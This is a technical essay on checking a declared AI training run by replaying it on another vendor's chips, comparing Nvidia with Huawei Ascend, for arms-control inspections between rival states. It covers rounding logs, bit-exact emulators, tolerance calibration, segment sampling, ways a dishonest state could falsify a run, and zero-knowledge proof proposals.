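A tolerance wide enough to allow legitimate rounding differences can also let false declarations pass. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows this for inference on Nvidia's A100 and H100. Using a different attention implementation in the replay made the results about ten times as far apart as changing the chip alone would have, so a verifier could have noticed. Using a different batch size made them only 8% further apart than the chip change alone, too little to distinguish from the ordinary difference between the chips.

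If the verifier could reproduce the prover's rounding exactly, any mismatch would count against the prover, and the verifier could go back to comparing hashes. To make this possible, either the prover can record how its results rounded so that the verifier can round the same way, or the verifier can compute in software what the prover's chip would have returned.

### Rounding logs

Srivastava and colleagues developed the first approach. Both parties calculate in a more precise format than the one they train in, so that most differences between the chips fall in digits they then round away. The experiments used FP64, which has 53 significant bits, and rounded to FP32, which has 24. The procedure works as follows:

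1. The prover computes the output of a layer in FP64.
2. It rounds every number in the output to FP32 and writes one log entry for each: "up", "down" or "ignore".
3. It passes the rounded output to the next layer, and does the same in the backward pass.
4. The verifier repeats the calculation on its own chip. If it rounded a number down and the entry is "up", or the reverse, it switches to the prover's direction.
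5. Both parties hash the weights at regular intervals. If the declaration is true, the hashes match.

The log is necessary because two nearly equal results can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Take the FP32 numbers 1 and 1.00000012, which are neighbors, and measure positions between them as a share of the gap:

| Prover's FP64 result | Verifier's FP64 result | Rounded without the log | Log entry | Effect on the verifier |
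|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5001 | 0.4999 | 1.00000012 and 1 | up | changes 1 to 1.00000012 |
| 0.3000 | 0.2998 | 1 and 1 | down | none |
| 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 1 and 1 | ignore | none |

The last row shows why the prover can't record every direction. Both chips round to 1, but the prover rounds down and the verifier rounds up. If the prover recorded "down", the verifier would wrongly switch to the FP32 number below 1. The prover therefore records "ignore" whenever its result is within a threshold τ of the rounded number. In the table, τ is 0.25 of the gap.

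The verifier always ends up with the prover's number if the two FP64 results differ by less than both τ and 0.5 − τ. To choose τ, Srivastava and colleagues ran each type of layer on different GPUs and looked for the largest value at which every case where the GPUs rounded differently would still be logged. They found values of 0.305 for convolutions, 0.465 for ordinary matrix multiplications and 0.499 for normalization. Convolutions needed the widest safety margin because their results differed most between GPUs.

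### Exact replication on three Nvidia GPUs

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three Nvidia GPUs. Every pairing produced bit-identical training runs, both for the image classifier ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and for GPT-2 (117 million). Without the log, the weights diverged, even when both GPUs calculated in FP64 and rounded to FP32 after every layer.

The verifier made only about 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2, although the GPT-2 log had about 92 million entries per step. Coarser rounding reduced the number of corrections further. When the experimenters also dropped the last five bits of each FP32 number, the verifier had nothing to correct, and the models were about as good as before. But one uncorrected number is enough to break the match, so this result does not show that a prover could safely omit the log for a much longer run.

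With unoptimized code, rounding and logging made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. A GPT-2 step went from 8 seconds to 11 for the prover and 13.5 for the verifier. These figures may leave out the slowdown from FP64 itself, since the baseline is described only as a run without rounding or disk writes. That slowdown would be large on chips built for AI. An H100 does about 67 trillion FP64 matrix operations per second, compared with 989 trillion in BF16.

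Ascend chips may not support FP64 matrix multiplication. *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) lists formats up to FP32 for the 910B's Cube unit, and the older 910A has no FP32 matrix units.

A large BF16 run could use the same method at lower precision, by logging how FP32 totals round to BF16. Ordinary kernels already calculate such totals, so the extra precision would add little overhead. But the safety margin would be much smaller, because FP64 has 29 more significant bits than FP32, while FP32 has only 16 more than BF16. When large products nearly cancel, two chips' FP32 totals could differ by more than the gap between adjacent BF16 values, and the log could no longer make them round to the same value. For those numbers, the prover might have to record the whole result and the verifier might have to check it against a tolerance. Nobody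 seems to have tried this, on Ascend or elsewhere, and Srivastava and colleagues leave training across several chips to future work.

### Storing the log

Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte (3⁵ = 243, and a byte has 256 values). This brings the GPT-2 log down to 22 megabytes per step, or 20 after ordinary file compression. A step covered only 512 tokens, so the log takes about 43 kilobytes per token. Training even a model this small on a trillion tokens would produce a log of about 43 petabytes.

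A larger model produces more numbers per token. If the log grows in proportion to the number of layers and their width, a model with 60 layers of width 4,096 would need about 27 times as much storage per token as GPT-2, which has 12 layers of width 768. Its log would take more than 1,000 petabytes per trillion tokens. Saving a full checkpoint of China Telecom's model every 100 steps would take 3.4 petabytes over a run of 100,000 steps.

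Better compression would shrink the log, but it would still be far too large to keep for a whole run. With τ at 0.465, only about 7% of results are far enough from a rounded number to be logged as "up" or "down". An ideal code would therefore need about 0.44 bits per entry instead of 1.6, making the log almost four times smaller.

A prover with deterministic software might not have to keep the log. It could rerun a segment and write the log when the verifier asks, as with the intermediate values of single operations. At 43 kilobytes per token, the log for one step of 4 million tokens would take up 172 gigabytes. For the 60-layer model, it would take up about 4.6 terabytes, not much more than a single checkpoint of China Telecom's model.

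Reproducing the rounding exactly depends on decisions the prover makes before training. Huawei's `--deterministic setting` for single operations and its equivalent for HCCL are both off by default. The original run would also have to round at the points the log covers. Adding the logging code later must not change which kernels the software chooses or how it fuses them. The prover could test this by logging a few segments itself and checking that the hashes still match.

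The log would be tiny if the prover had one of the verifier's chips, because the prover could run the segment on both chips and record only the numbers that rounded differently, about 20 per step in the GPT-2 test. Export controls might prevent the prover from getting that chip, but an exact emulator of it would serve the same purpose.

### False entries in the log

A dishonest prover could write false entries to steer the verifier's calculation. Srivastava and colleagues consider a prover that knows which GPU the verifier will use. If n results lie close to a rounding boundary, the prover can pick whichever of the 2ⁿ combinations of rounding decisions (about a million when n = 20) produces the model it likes best.

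They argue that this achieves little. All of those models come from the declared data and settings, so the prover can't use the log to insert a backdoor of its choice. Changing the GPU had also changed the weights far less than shuffling the data did, so a client who would accept any random order of the data should have little reason to object to any of these models. They leave a full analysis of manipulated logs to future work.

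The argument is stronger in one respect for an arms-control verifier, who mainly wants to know which data and how much computing the prover used. Choosing between rounding directions doesn't change either of these.

However, the argument holds only if the verifier follows the log just near a boundary, and the published correction rule doesn't include a check for this. Suppose the verifier's result is 0.1 of the way from 1 to the next FP32 number. It correctly rounds to 1, but a false "up" entry in the log would move it to the next number. A dishonest prover could do this to millions of results in a single step. Each change would be about one part in 10 million in FP32, but could be almost 0.8% in BF16.

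The verifier can prevent this by accepting a correction only if its own result is close enough to the rounding boundary for ordinary differences between the chips to explain the correction. It should also count the corrections, because thousands in one step would be suspicious if honest runs need about 20. Both limits require some calibration, so the method still needs tolerances, but they apply to single rounding decisions, before differences between the chips can grow.

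### Emulating Nvidia chips

The verifier can emulate the prover's chip, which adds work for the verifier but lets the prover keep its usual kernels and number formats. Hawkeye, by Badash and colleagues, does this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Its simulators for Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace GPUs matched the hardware in all 100,000 random tests on 16 × 16 blocks. They also reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

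Those tests compared Hawkeye with kernels written for the purpose, so Badash and colleagues knew the order of addition. In a real training run, the order depends on which kernel the vendor's library picks. They leave determining that order, and reproducing attention, to future work.

Cankaya built an emulator that reproduces a language model's whole forward pass on a CPU. Besides the rules of the Tensor Core, it follows each kernel's order of addition, every rounding to BF16 and the compiler's fused multiply-adds. The tests used Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers:

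| Part of the model | GPUs | Differences from the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | none |
| Attention block, 4,000 tokens | A100 | none in 71 million numbers |
| All 36 layers, 32 and 250 tokens | A100 | none |

The feed-forward result depends on knowing the right kernel. The first version of the emulator copied kernels from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open library, but PyTorch normally uses the closed cuBLAS. On an L40 with a 256-token prompt, 71% of the numbers from one multiplication differed from PyTorch's output, usually by one or two units in the last place. Cankaya then took the catalog of kernels that cuBLAS uses for each shape and matched them to four orders of addition. The differences disappeared except on the H100 with a 100-token prompt, where cuBLAS used a kernel whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out, and 38% of the numbers from one multiplication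 were wrong.

An emulator with even one wrong kernel is therefore of little use for comparing hashes. The gap on the H100 disappears for longer prompts, and training batches are usually much longer than 100 tokens. But training uses matrix shapes that don't occur in inference, and the catalog would have to cover those too.

For exponentials and square roots, Cankaya measured the GPU's output for every possible input and stored the results. Xie and Su worked out formulas that make such tables unnecessary. Full tables for eight functions would take about 128 gigabytes, while the numbers in the formulas take less than 10 kilobytes. An emulator can therefore calculate these functions quickly on any processor.

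The formulas also copy the hardware's shortcuts. For example, the unit squares a number when it computes sines and cosines, and Xie and Su found that its results match a squaring circuit that leaves out some of the smallest partial products. A more accurate calculation would produce bits that don't match the chip's. Xie and Su didn't test a Hopper GPU, so a verifier who wanted to emulate an H100 would have to test the formulas on one first or use Cankaya's tables.

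Cankaya's emulator doesn't cover the backward pass, the optimizer or the sums across chips. The optimizer should be fairly easy to add, because it handles each weight separately with a few basic operations. The backward pass is harder, because the emulator would need the order of addition in another set of kernels. The original run must also have used deterministic kernels, since no emulator can predict the order in which atomic additions arrived.

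### What an Ascend emulator would need

Emulation is much closer to working for a verifier who checks an Nvidia run than for one who checks an Ascend run:

| Part | Emulating Nvidia | Emulating Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | tested models for several generations | no published model |
| Exponentials and similar functions | formulas tested on three generations | no published formulas |
| Choice of kernels | partial catalog for inference | no published catalog |
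| Backward pass | not done | not done |
| Sums across chips | order needed from NCCL | order needed from HCCL |

*HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) offers a clue to only one of the open questions about the Cube unit, which is how many products it adds at a time. The paper describes the unit as an array of elements that each take in 256 bits and can process 64 four-bit numbers in one dot product. If the same width applies to BF16, each element would add 16 products at a time, as the H100 does.

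The verifier would next need a catalog of CANN's kernels, listing each kernel's block sizes, the order in which it processes the blocks, and every point where it rounds. The catalog would also need to show whether a kernel sums a group of products and adds the result to the running total with a single rounding, or rounds that addition separately. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* records this detail for Nvidia kernels.

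Huawei's *CPU Twin Debugging* describes how developers can compile an Ascend kernel for an ordinary processor and step through it. Anyone with the kernel's source code could use this to find its order of operations, which could help them reproduce the chip's rounding. The tool is for debugging, so a verifier would have to test whether its results match the chip's bit for bit.

To emulate the sums across chips, the verifier needs the gradient from every chip in the original run and the order in which HCCL or NCCL combined them. It doesn't need the same number of machines, because one machine can calculate the gradients one at a time and add them in the recorded order. But the verifier can't skip part of the batch, since every gradient affects the final weights.

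A prover could give the verifier access to Ascend hardware to build the emulator, or provide the emulator itself. The verifier could then test the emulator on inputs it chooses. For a Chinese verifier checking an American run on Nvidia chips, much of this work is already public.

### How slow emulation would be

On an Apple M4 Pro processor, Hawkeye took 48 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices the way an H100 does. An H100 running at full speed would take about 0.14 milliseconds, so the emulation was roughly 350,000 times slower. Badash and colleagues regard their code as a baseline and suggest faster versions that use integer arithmetic on GPUs.

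Cankaya is more optimistic and estimates that reproducing the rounding takes "at least" ten times as long as ordinary CPU arithmetic. For a server processor with 192 cores, that means at most about 1.6 trillion operations per second. Hawkeye ran at about 2.9 billion on the M4 Pro. The difference in processors explains only part of this gap, so Cankaya's estimate assumes much faster code than Hawkeye's.

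To see what this means for training, take one step of a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token, with a batch of 4 million tokens. At about six operations per parameter and token, the step needs 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations:

| Method | Time on one processor |
|---|---|
| Normal training on an H100 at full speed | 8 minutes |
| Emulation at Cankaya's estimated speed | at least 3.4 days |
| Emulation at Hawkeye's measured speed | 5.3 years |

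A GPU emulator might come close to the middle figure. The general-purpose cores of an H100 can do roughly 15 trillion integer operations per second. If each emulated product took ten operations, emulation would be about 300 times slower than normal training, and 128 GPUs would finish the step in about 20 minutes. This rough estimate suggests that a verifier could emulate only a few selected steps. Making the original run repeatable also slows the prover's training. According to *DASH*, the deterministic backward pass of FlashAttention-3 has up to 37.9% lower throughput than the ordinary one.

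If the prover has declared the inputs and output of a multiplication, the verifier can avoid most of the emulation by recomputing only a random sample of the numbers in the output. At Hawkeye's speed, each number takes about 3 microseconds, so the verifier could check a million of them in 3 seconds on a desktop processor. If the prover had falsified one number in 100,000, the chance of missing all the false ones would be about 0.005%.

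Random checks could still miss a handful of false numbers. The verifier can also quickly check the full output against a tolerance on its own chips, which would limit how large those errors could be. It could then use the emulator to settle any result that falls outside the tolerance. For an Ascend run, the emulator would have to model the Cube unit and the relevant kernel's order of addition exactly, but not the whole training system.

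A third route is for the prover to train from the start with arithmetic that gives the same bits on every supported chip. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this across Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors, at 5.2 to 6.8 times the usual runtime. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) did it for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, which added 11.8% to 60.5% to the step time at larger input sizes.

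## Carrying out a cross-vendor check between rival states

Most training runs will use ordinary kernels, which don't produce bit-identical results on every chip. Inspectors will therefore have to port the code to the other vendor's chips, calibrate a tolerance for numerical differences, and resolve the alarms raised when a difference exceeds it. They will have to do all of this in cooperation with a state they don't trust.

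American inspectors might want to check China Telecom's Ascend run by repeating it on Nvidia chips. No states have carried out an inspection like this. The published proposals describe where the replay could take place and who would own the machines, but they do not solve most of the problems that come from using different chips.

### The site and the machines

The prover doesn't want its weights or data to leave its control, and the verifier doesn't want to rely on machines that the prover could have altered. In the design by Baker and colleagues, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips in the trusted cluster. The prover guards the room around the cluster, blocks outside communication and checks people as they leave. The verifier can therefore bring chips it trusts, although American inspectors might need an exemption from US export controls to take Nvidia's best chips to China.

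Both states still have to accept the cluster as secure, which Scher and Thiergart considered very hard to achieve. Cankaya drops this requirement in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and advises against trying to build AI chips that rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

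Cankaya proposes putting three small clusters inside the prover's site, perhaps only three server racks in total. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three receive the same data through optical splitters, which are pieces of glass with no electronics to tamper with. The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.

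The clusters should use different hardware and software, so that a single vulnerability doesn't affect all of them. But a tolerance makes it harder for the clusters to agree. If the tolerance is 3.6% of the distance the weights moved, and the three replays give gaps of 3.5%, 3.6% and 3.7%, the clusters may disagree about whether the segment passes even though all three are working correctly. Under Cankaya's rules, a disagreement blocks the verdict and starts an investigation. The parties could instead agree on a borderline range, say from 3% to 4%, and send any segment with a gap in that range straight to a second check.

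Cankaya allows the replay to use different chips from the prover's, as long as the prover records everything that affects rounding. This includes the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and custom kernels, and the batch size. A verifier could use this record to emulate an Nvidia run, but checking an Ascend run would in practice require a tolerance for numerical differences, because the Cube unit's rounding rules are still unknown.

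### Porting the training code

If the verifier rewrites the Ascend code for Nvidia chips, it has to see the code, and its own mistakes could make an honest prover look guilty. If the prover does the rewriting, the code can stay secret, but the prover could make the port slightly wrong on purpose to widen the tolerance.

A reasonable compromise is for the prover to write the port and the verifier to choose the tests. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing training code into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update rule, and letting the verifier substitute a backward pass it knows is correct. They intend the substitution to catch malicious code, but it would also leave the verifier less ported code to check. They add that provers may have to submit two versions of their code, one structured for checking and one that runs at the original speed, so that the verifier can confirm that the outputs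 are similar enough. The verifier could compare an Ascend original with its Nvidia port in the same way.

To test single operations, the parties could run a 64-bit reference calculation on an ordinary processor, much as Huawei's checking tool does, and compare both chips' results with it. The verifier should choose the inputs after the prover has committed to both versions. If the Ascend result is close to the reference and the Nvidia result isn't, the port is probably wrong. The Ling Team's experience showed that the tests should also cover gradients and communication between chips.

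Once the port passes, both sides should approve it and commit to its hash before the verifier picks any segments. Otherwise the prover could blame the port for every alarm. An honest prover still needs a way to challenge the port later, since some porting faults appear only rarely. To do so, it could be required to identify an operation in the disputed segment where the port's result is too far from the reference.

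### Honest runs for calibration

The verifier can't use the declared run as an honest example for calibration, because it is still checking whether that run was honest. Someone has to make new runs on Ascend chips. The prover owns most of those chips and gains from a large gap, so it might choose unusually unstable settings or supply chips it has altered to add small errors.

The verifier should therefore choose the checkpoints, data and settings from the range that the declared run used. It should also pick chips at random from the prover's cluster and watch the runs on them. With deterministic kernels, running each segment twice would reveal random errors but not consistent ones. To look for consistent errors, the verifier could compare the results of single operations with the 64-bit reference, and compare the prover's chips with Ascend chips obtained elsewhere. If the prover's chips were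 less accurate than the Ascend chips from elsewhere, the verifier would have grounds to reject the calibration.

The verifier has some reason to want a tolerance that is too tight, since a false accusation would mostly harm the prover. In a mutual agreement, though, each state is both a prover and a verifier. If the same tolerance applied to Ascend runs replayed on Nvidia chips and to Nvidia runs replayed on Ascend chips, a state that argued for a looser limit would also loosen the check on its rival. A state that planned to cheat might accept that, but an honest one would have less reason to exaggerate how loose the limit needs to be.

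The parties could also start from what the check has to catch. Suppose they agree that it must detect a prover who replaced 1% of the training examples. The inspectors could falsify 100 segments this way and count how many the check catches. If it catches all 100, they can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 97% of such segments. If no tolerance passes this test without rejecting honest segments, comparing checkpoints is not good enough for that pair of chips, and the parties would have to check single operations or use emulation.

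Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They list replicability among the problems that should not need significant research, and expect pilot programs to deal with the remaining difficulties. But their analysis of causes and remedies covers inference, not training. Their simplest remedy for rounding differences is to convert the model to integer arithmetic, which would not help a verifier replay a training run that used BF16.

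### Software updates

A large training run can last months, and the prover may update CANN or replace kernels during that time. The declaration therefore has to list the software versions used for each segment, and a new version may need a new calibration.

With deterministic kernels, the parties can quickly check whether a software update has changed their results by rerunning a fixed set of test segments after each update and comparing the hashes. If the hashes haven't changed, the old tolerance still applies. In Cankaya's earlier inference experiments, the update from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 would have passed this test, but the one from 11.8 to 12.1 would have failed.

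The verifier should keep its own software fixed for the whole inspection. If the prover used five versions of CANN, a verifier that uses one version of CUDA needs at most five calibrations, but one that uses three could need fifteen. The prover should keep its old software and some machines that can run it. Otherwise, the parties may be unable to settle an alarm about an early segment.

### How many segments to sample

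Let p be the share of segments that are false, β the chance that the check catches a false segment when the verifier replays it, and k the number of segments sampled. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − pβ)ᵏ

Cankaya uses this formula with β = 1, which suits exact replay. With a tolerance, β can be much lower. For a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, the verifier has to sample roughly this many:

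| False share of segments (p) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

The formula assumes that the verifier picks segments at random, that these make up only a small part of the run, and that β is about the same for every false segment. If a prover knows the tolerance and keeps every false segment safely within it, β is zero and no number of samples will expose them.

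A lower β also means more false alarms, because the verifier has to replay more segments. If p = 1%, β = 0.5 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the verifier should expect 600 samples to produce about three alarms from false segments and six from honest ones. Most alarms would be false even though the prover was cheating, so the verifier needs a good way to resolve them.

The required number of samples doesn't depend on the length of the run, so checking shorter segments takes less compute. In a run of 100,000 steps, 300 segments of 100 steps make up 30% of the training, while 300 single steps make up 0.3%. For a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token and trains on batches of 4 million tokens, 64 H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about a week to repeat the longer segments and less than two hours to repeat the single steps, not counting the time to load checkpoints.

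The best segment length also depends on how the prover cheats. If it falsified one step in every hundred, every 100-step segment would include a false step, but the effect on each segment could be too small to detect. Only 1% of single steps would be false, but those would be much easier to recognize.

Random sampling works badly against a prover who joins pieces of different training runs, which Baker and colleagues call "glue-ing", because only the segments at the joins are false. With one join among 1,000 segments, a sample of 300 would include it only 30% of the time. Baker and colleagues instead recommend testing every segment with checks that need little compute, such as whether the size of the weight changes jumps abruptly. That check requires all the checkpoints but no replay.

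### Settling an alarm

When the mismatch in a segment exceeds the tolerance, the verifier should first repeat the segment on its own chips to rule out a temporary fault there. The parties can then go through the operations one by one to find where the declared results fall outside their tolerances. Both checks use Nvidia chips, so neither can rule out that the mismatch comes from an unusual property of the Ascend chip rather than from dishonesty.

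Repeating the segment on Ascend chips could rule that out, but the chips would probably belong to the prover. Cankaya describes a way to use chips that the verifier doesn't trust. A small, simple computer that the verifier trusts controls the faster machine containing those chips. The small computer passes on the inputs, withholds the declared result, and compares the two results itself. A tampered machine can't simply return the declared result, because it hasn't been given it.

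However, the prover does know that result and could have stored it on the machine beforehand. Cankaya proposes wiping machines by filling their memory and storage with random data, then checking random positions to confirm that the data are still there. This would make it hard to hide a checkpoint as large as the one for China Telecom's model.

It would be easier to hide a short instruction to repeat the original deception, such as raising the learning rate by 1% whenever the chip detects the declared data. The verifier could test for this with decoy runs, which start from the same checkpoint but use slightly different data. If the gap between the Ascend and Nvidia results is normal for the decoys and large only for the declared data, the chip's ordinary rounding is unlikely to be the cause.

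An exact match on trustworthy Ascend chips would resolve the alarm in the prover's favour, but a mismatch would not prove guilt. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimated that silent data corruption occurs about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 such errors. If they were spread at random over 1,000 segments, they would affect between 10% and 63% of the segments. Honest segments could therefore fail an exact comparison quite often, unless the prover had detected and corrected the errors during training. Checking single steps instead of whole segments would reduce the affected share to between 0.1% and 1%. Distinguishing these errors from deliberate changes remains an open problem.

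If the technical checks don't settle the matter, Baker and colleagues suggest the following steps, in increasing order of severity:

1. The verifier asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It samples the suspicious part of the run more heavily.
3. The prover allows more intrusive checks, such as tests that reveal more information or direct inspection of the code.
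4. In an extreme case, the verifier demands that the prover shut down some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

They also suggest partial penalties, which would discourage a state from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to prove.

Cankaya expects a state not to cheat if the chance of detection times what it would lose if caught exceeds the expected gain. That calculation changes if the state can pass off alarms as malfunctions. But an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on an investigation procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the details of this procedure.

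### The cost of exact repetition

Critics of exact replay object that it would require developers to rework their whole software stack. The framework, mathematical libraries, communication library, compiler, custom kernels and data loading would all have to be deterministic, and any update could break this determinism. Much of this code belongs to chip vendors, so developers can't fix it themselves. The extra work would burden honest developers too, and might encourage them to move to computers outside the agreement.

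For inference, Cankaya's earlier experiments are a good answer to this objection, since unmodified software usually gave identical bits when the setup stayed the same. Getting identical bits is harder in training, but the measured slowdown is moderate in some setups. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s and found that deterministic kernels slowed training by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with 8,192.

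Deterministic settings could slow training much more when the chips in one server share each matrix multiplication. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested settings that reduced communication bandwidth by 64% to 89% for large all-reduce operations within a server. They expect a custom kernel to avoid most of this loss, but haven't built one. Smaller developers might need help to write such kernels.

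A replay on another vendor's chips avoids part of this burden, because a tolerance can allow for random variation in the original run. But without deterministic training, the prover can't recreate missing checkpoints and logs, and the parties can't rerun the training exactly to settle an alarm. So it would be sensible to require deterministic training where the prover can manage it, even if the first check uses a tolerance.

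### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the replay on the verifier's chips. It is a file that shows, without revealing the private data, that someone carried out a computation correctly. In the system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, the prover's chips publish hashes of intermediate results during training, and devices on the network record hashes of the data that pass between servers. The verifier later picks a step, and the prover reruns it on its own chips and produces a proof that randomly chosen numbers from the step follow from the committed inputs. The final proof is about 200 kilobytes, and the verifier can check it without an AI accelerator.

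The three proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Chips that repeat the steps | Do they have to match the original chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | the verifier's, in a trusted cluster | no, if the parties can control the differences or model them statistically |
| Cankaya | three parties' chips, inside the prover's site | no, if the replay can reproduce the original arithmetic |
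| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | the prover's own | yes, but the verifier needs none |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this is the cost of deterministic training. Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. About 10,600 checks, most covering a single operation, would together cost about $326,000. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The new design is much cheaper because the GPUs do the calculation and the proof covers only a sample of the results.

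These are projections for an unbuilt system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months. No one has yet produced one for the backward pass of a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The team calls this the riskiest part of the plan, because a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

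Differences between chips are a problem here too, because the proof has to follow the exact arithmetic of the chip that did the training. The main part of the proposed system is designed for a chip that adds one product at a time and rounds each sum to the nearest value. An H100 adds 16 at a time and drops the extra bits, so an honest H100 run could fail the check until the designers account for this difference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that every type of chip currently needs its own version, and list a general method among their open problems. For an Ascend run, they would need the same unpublished details of the Cube unit that someone building an emulator would need.
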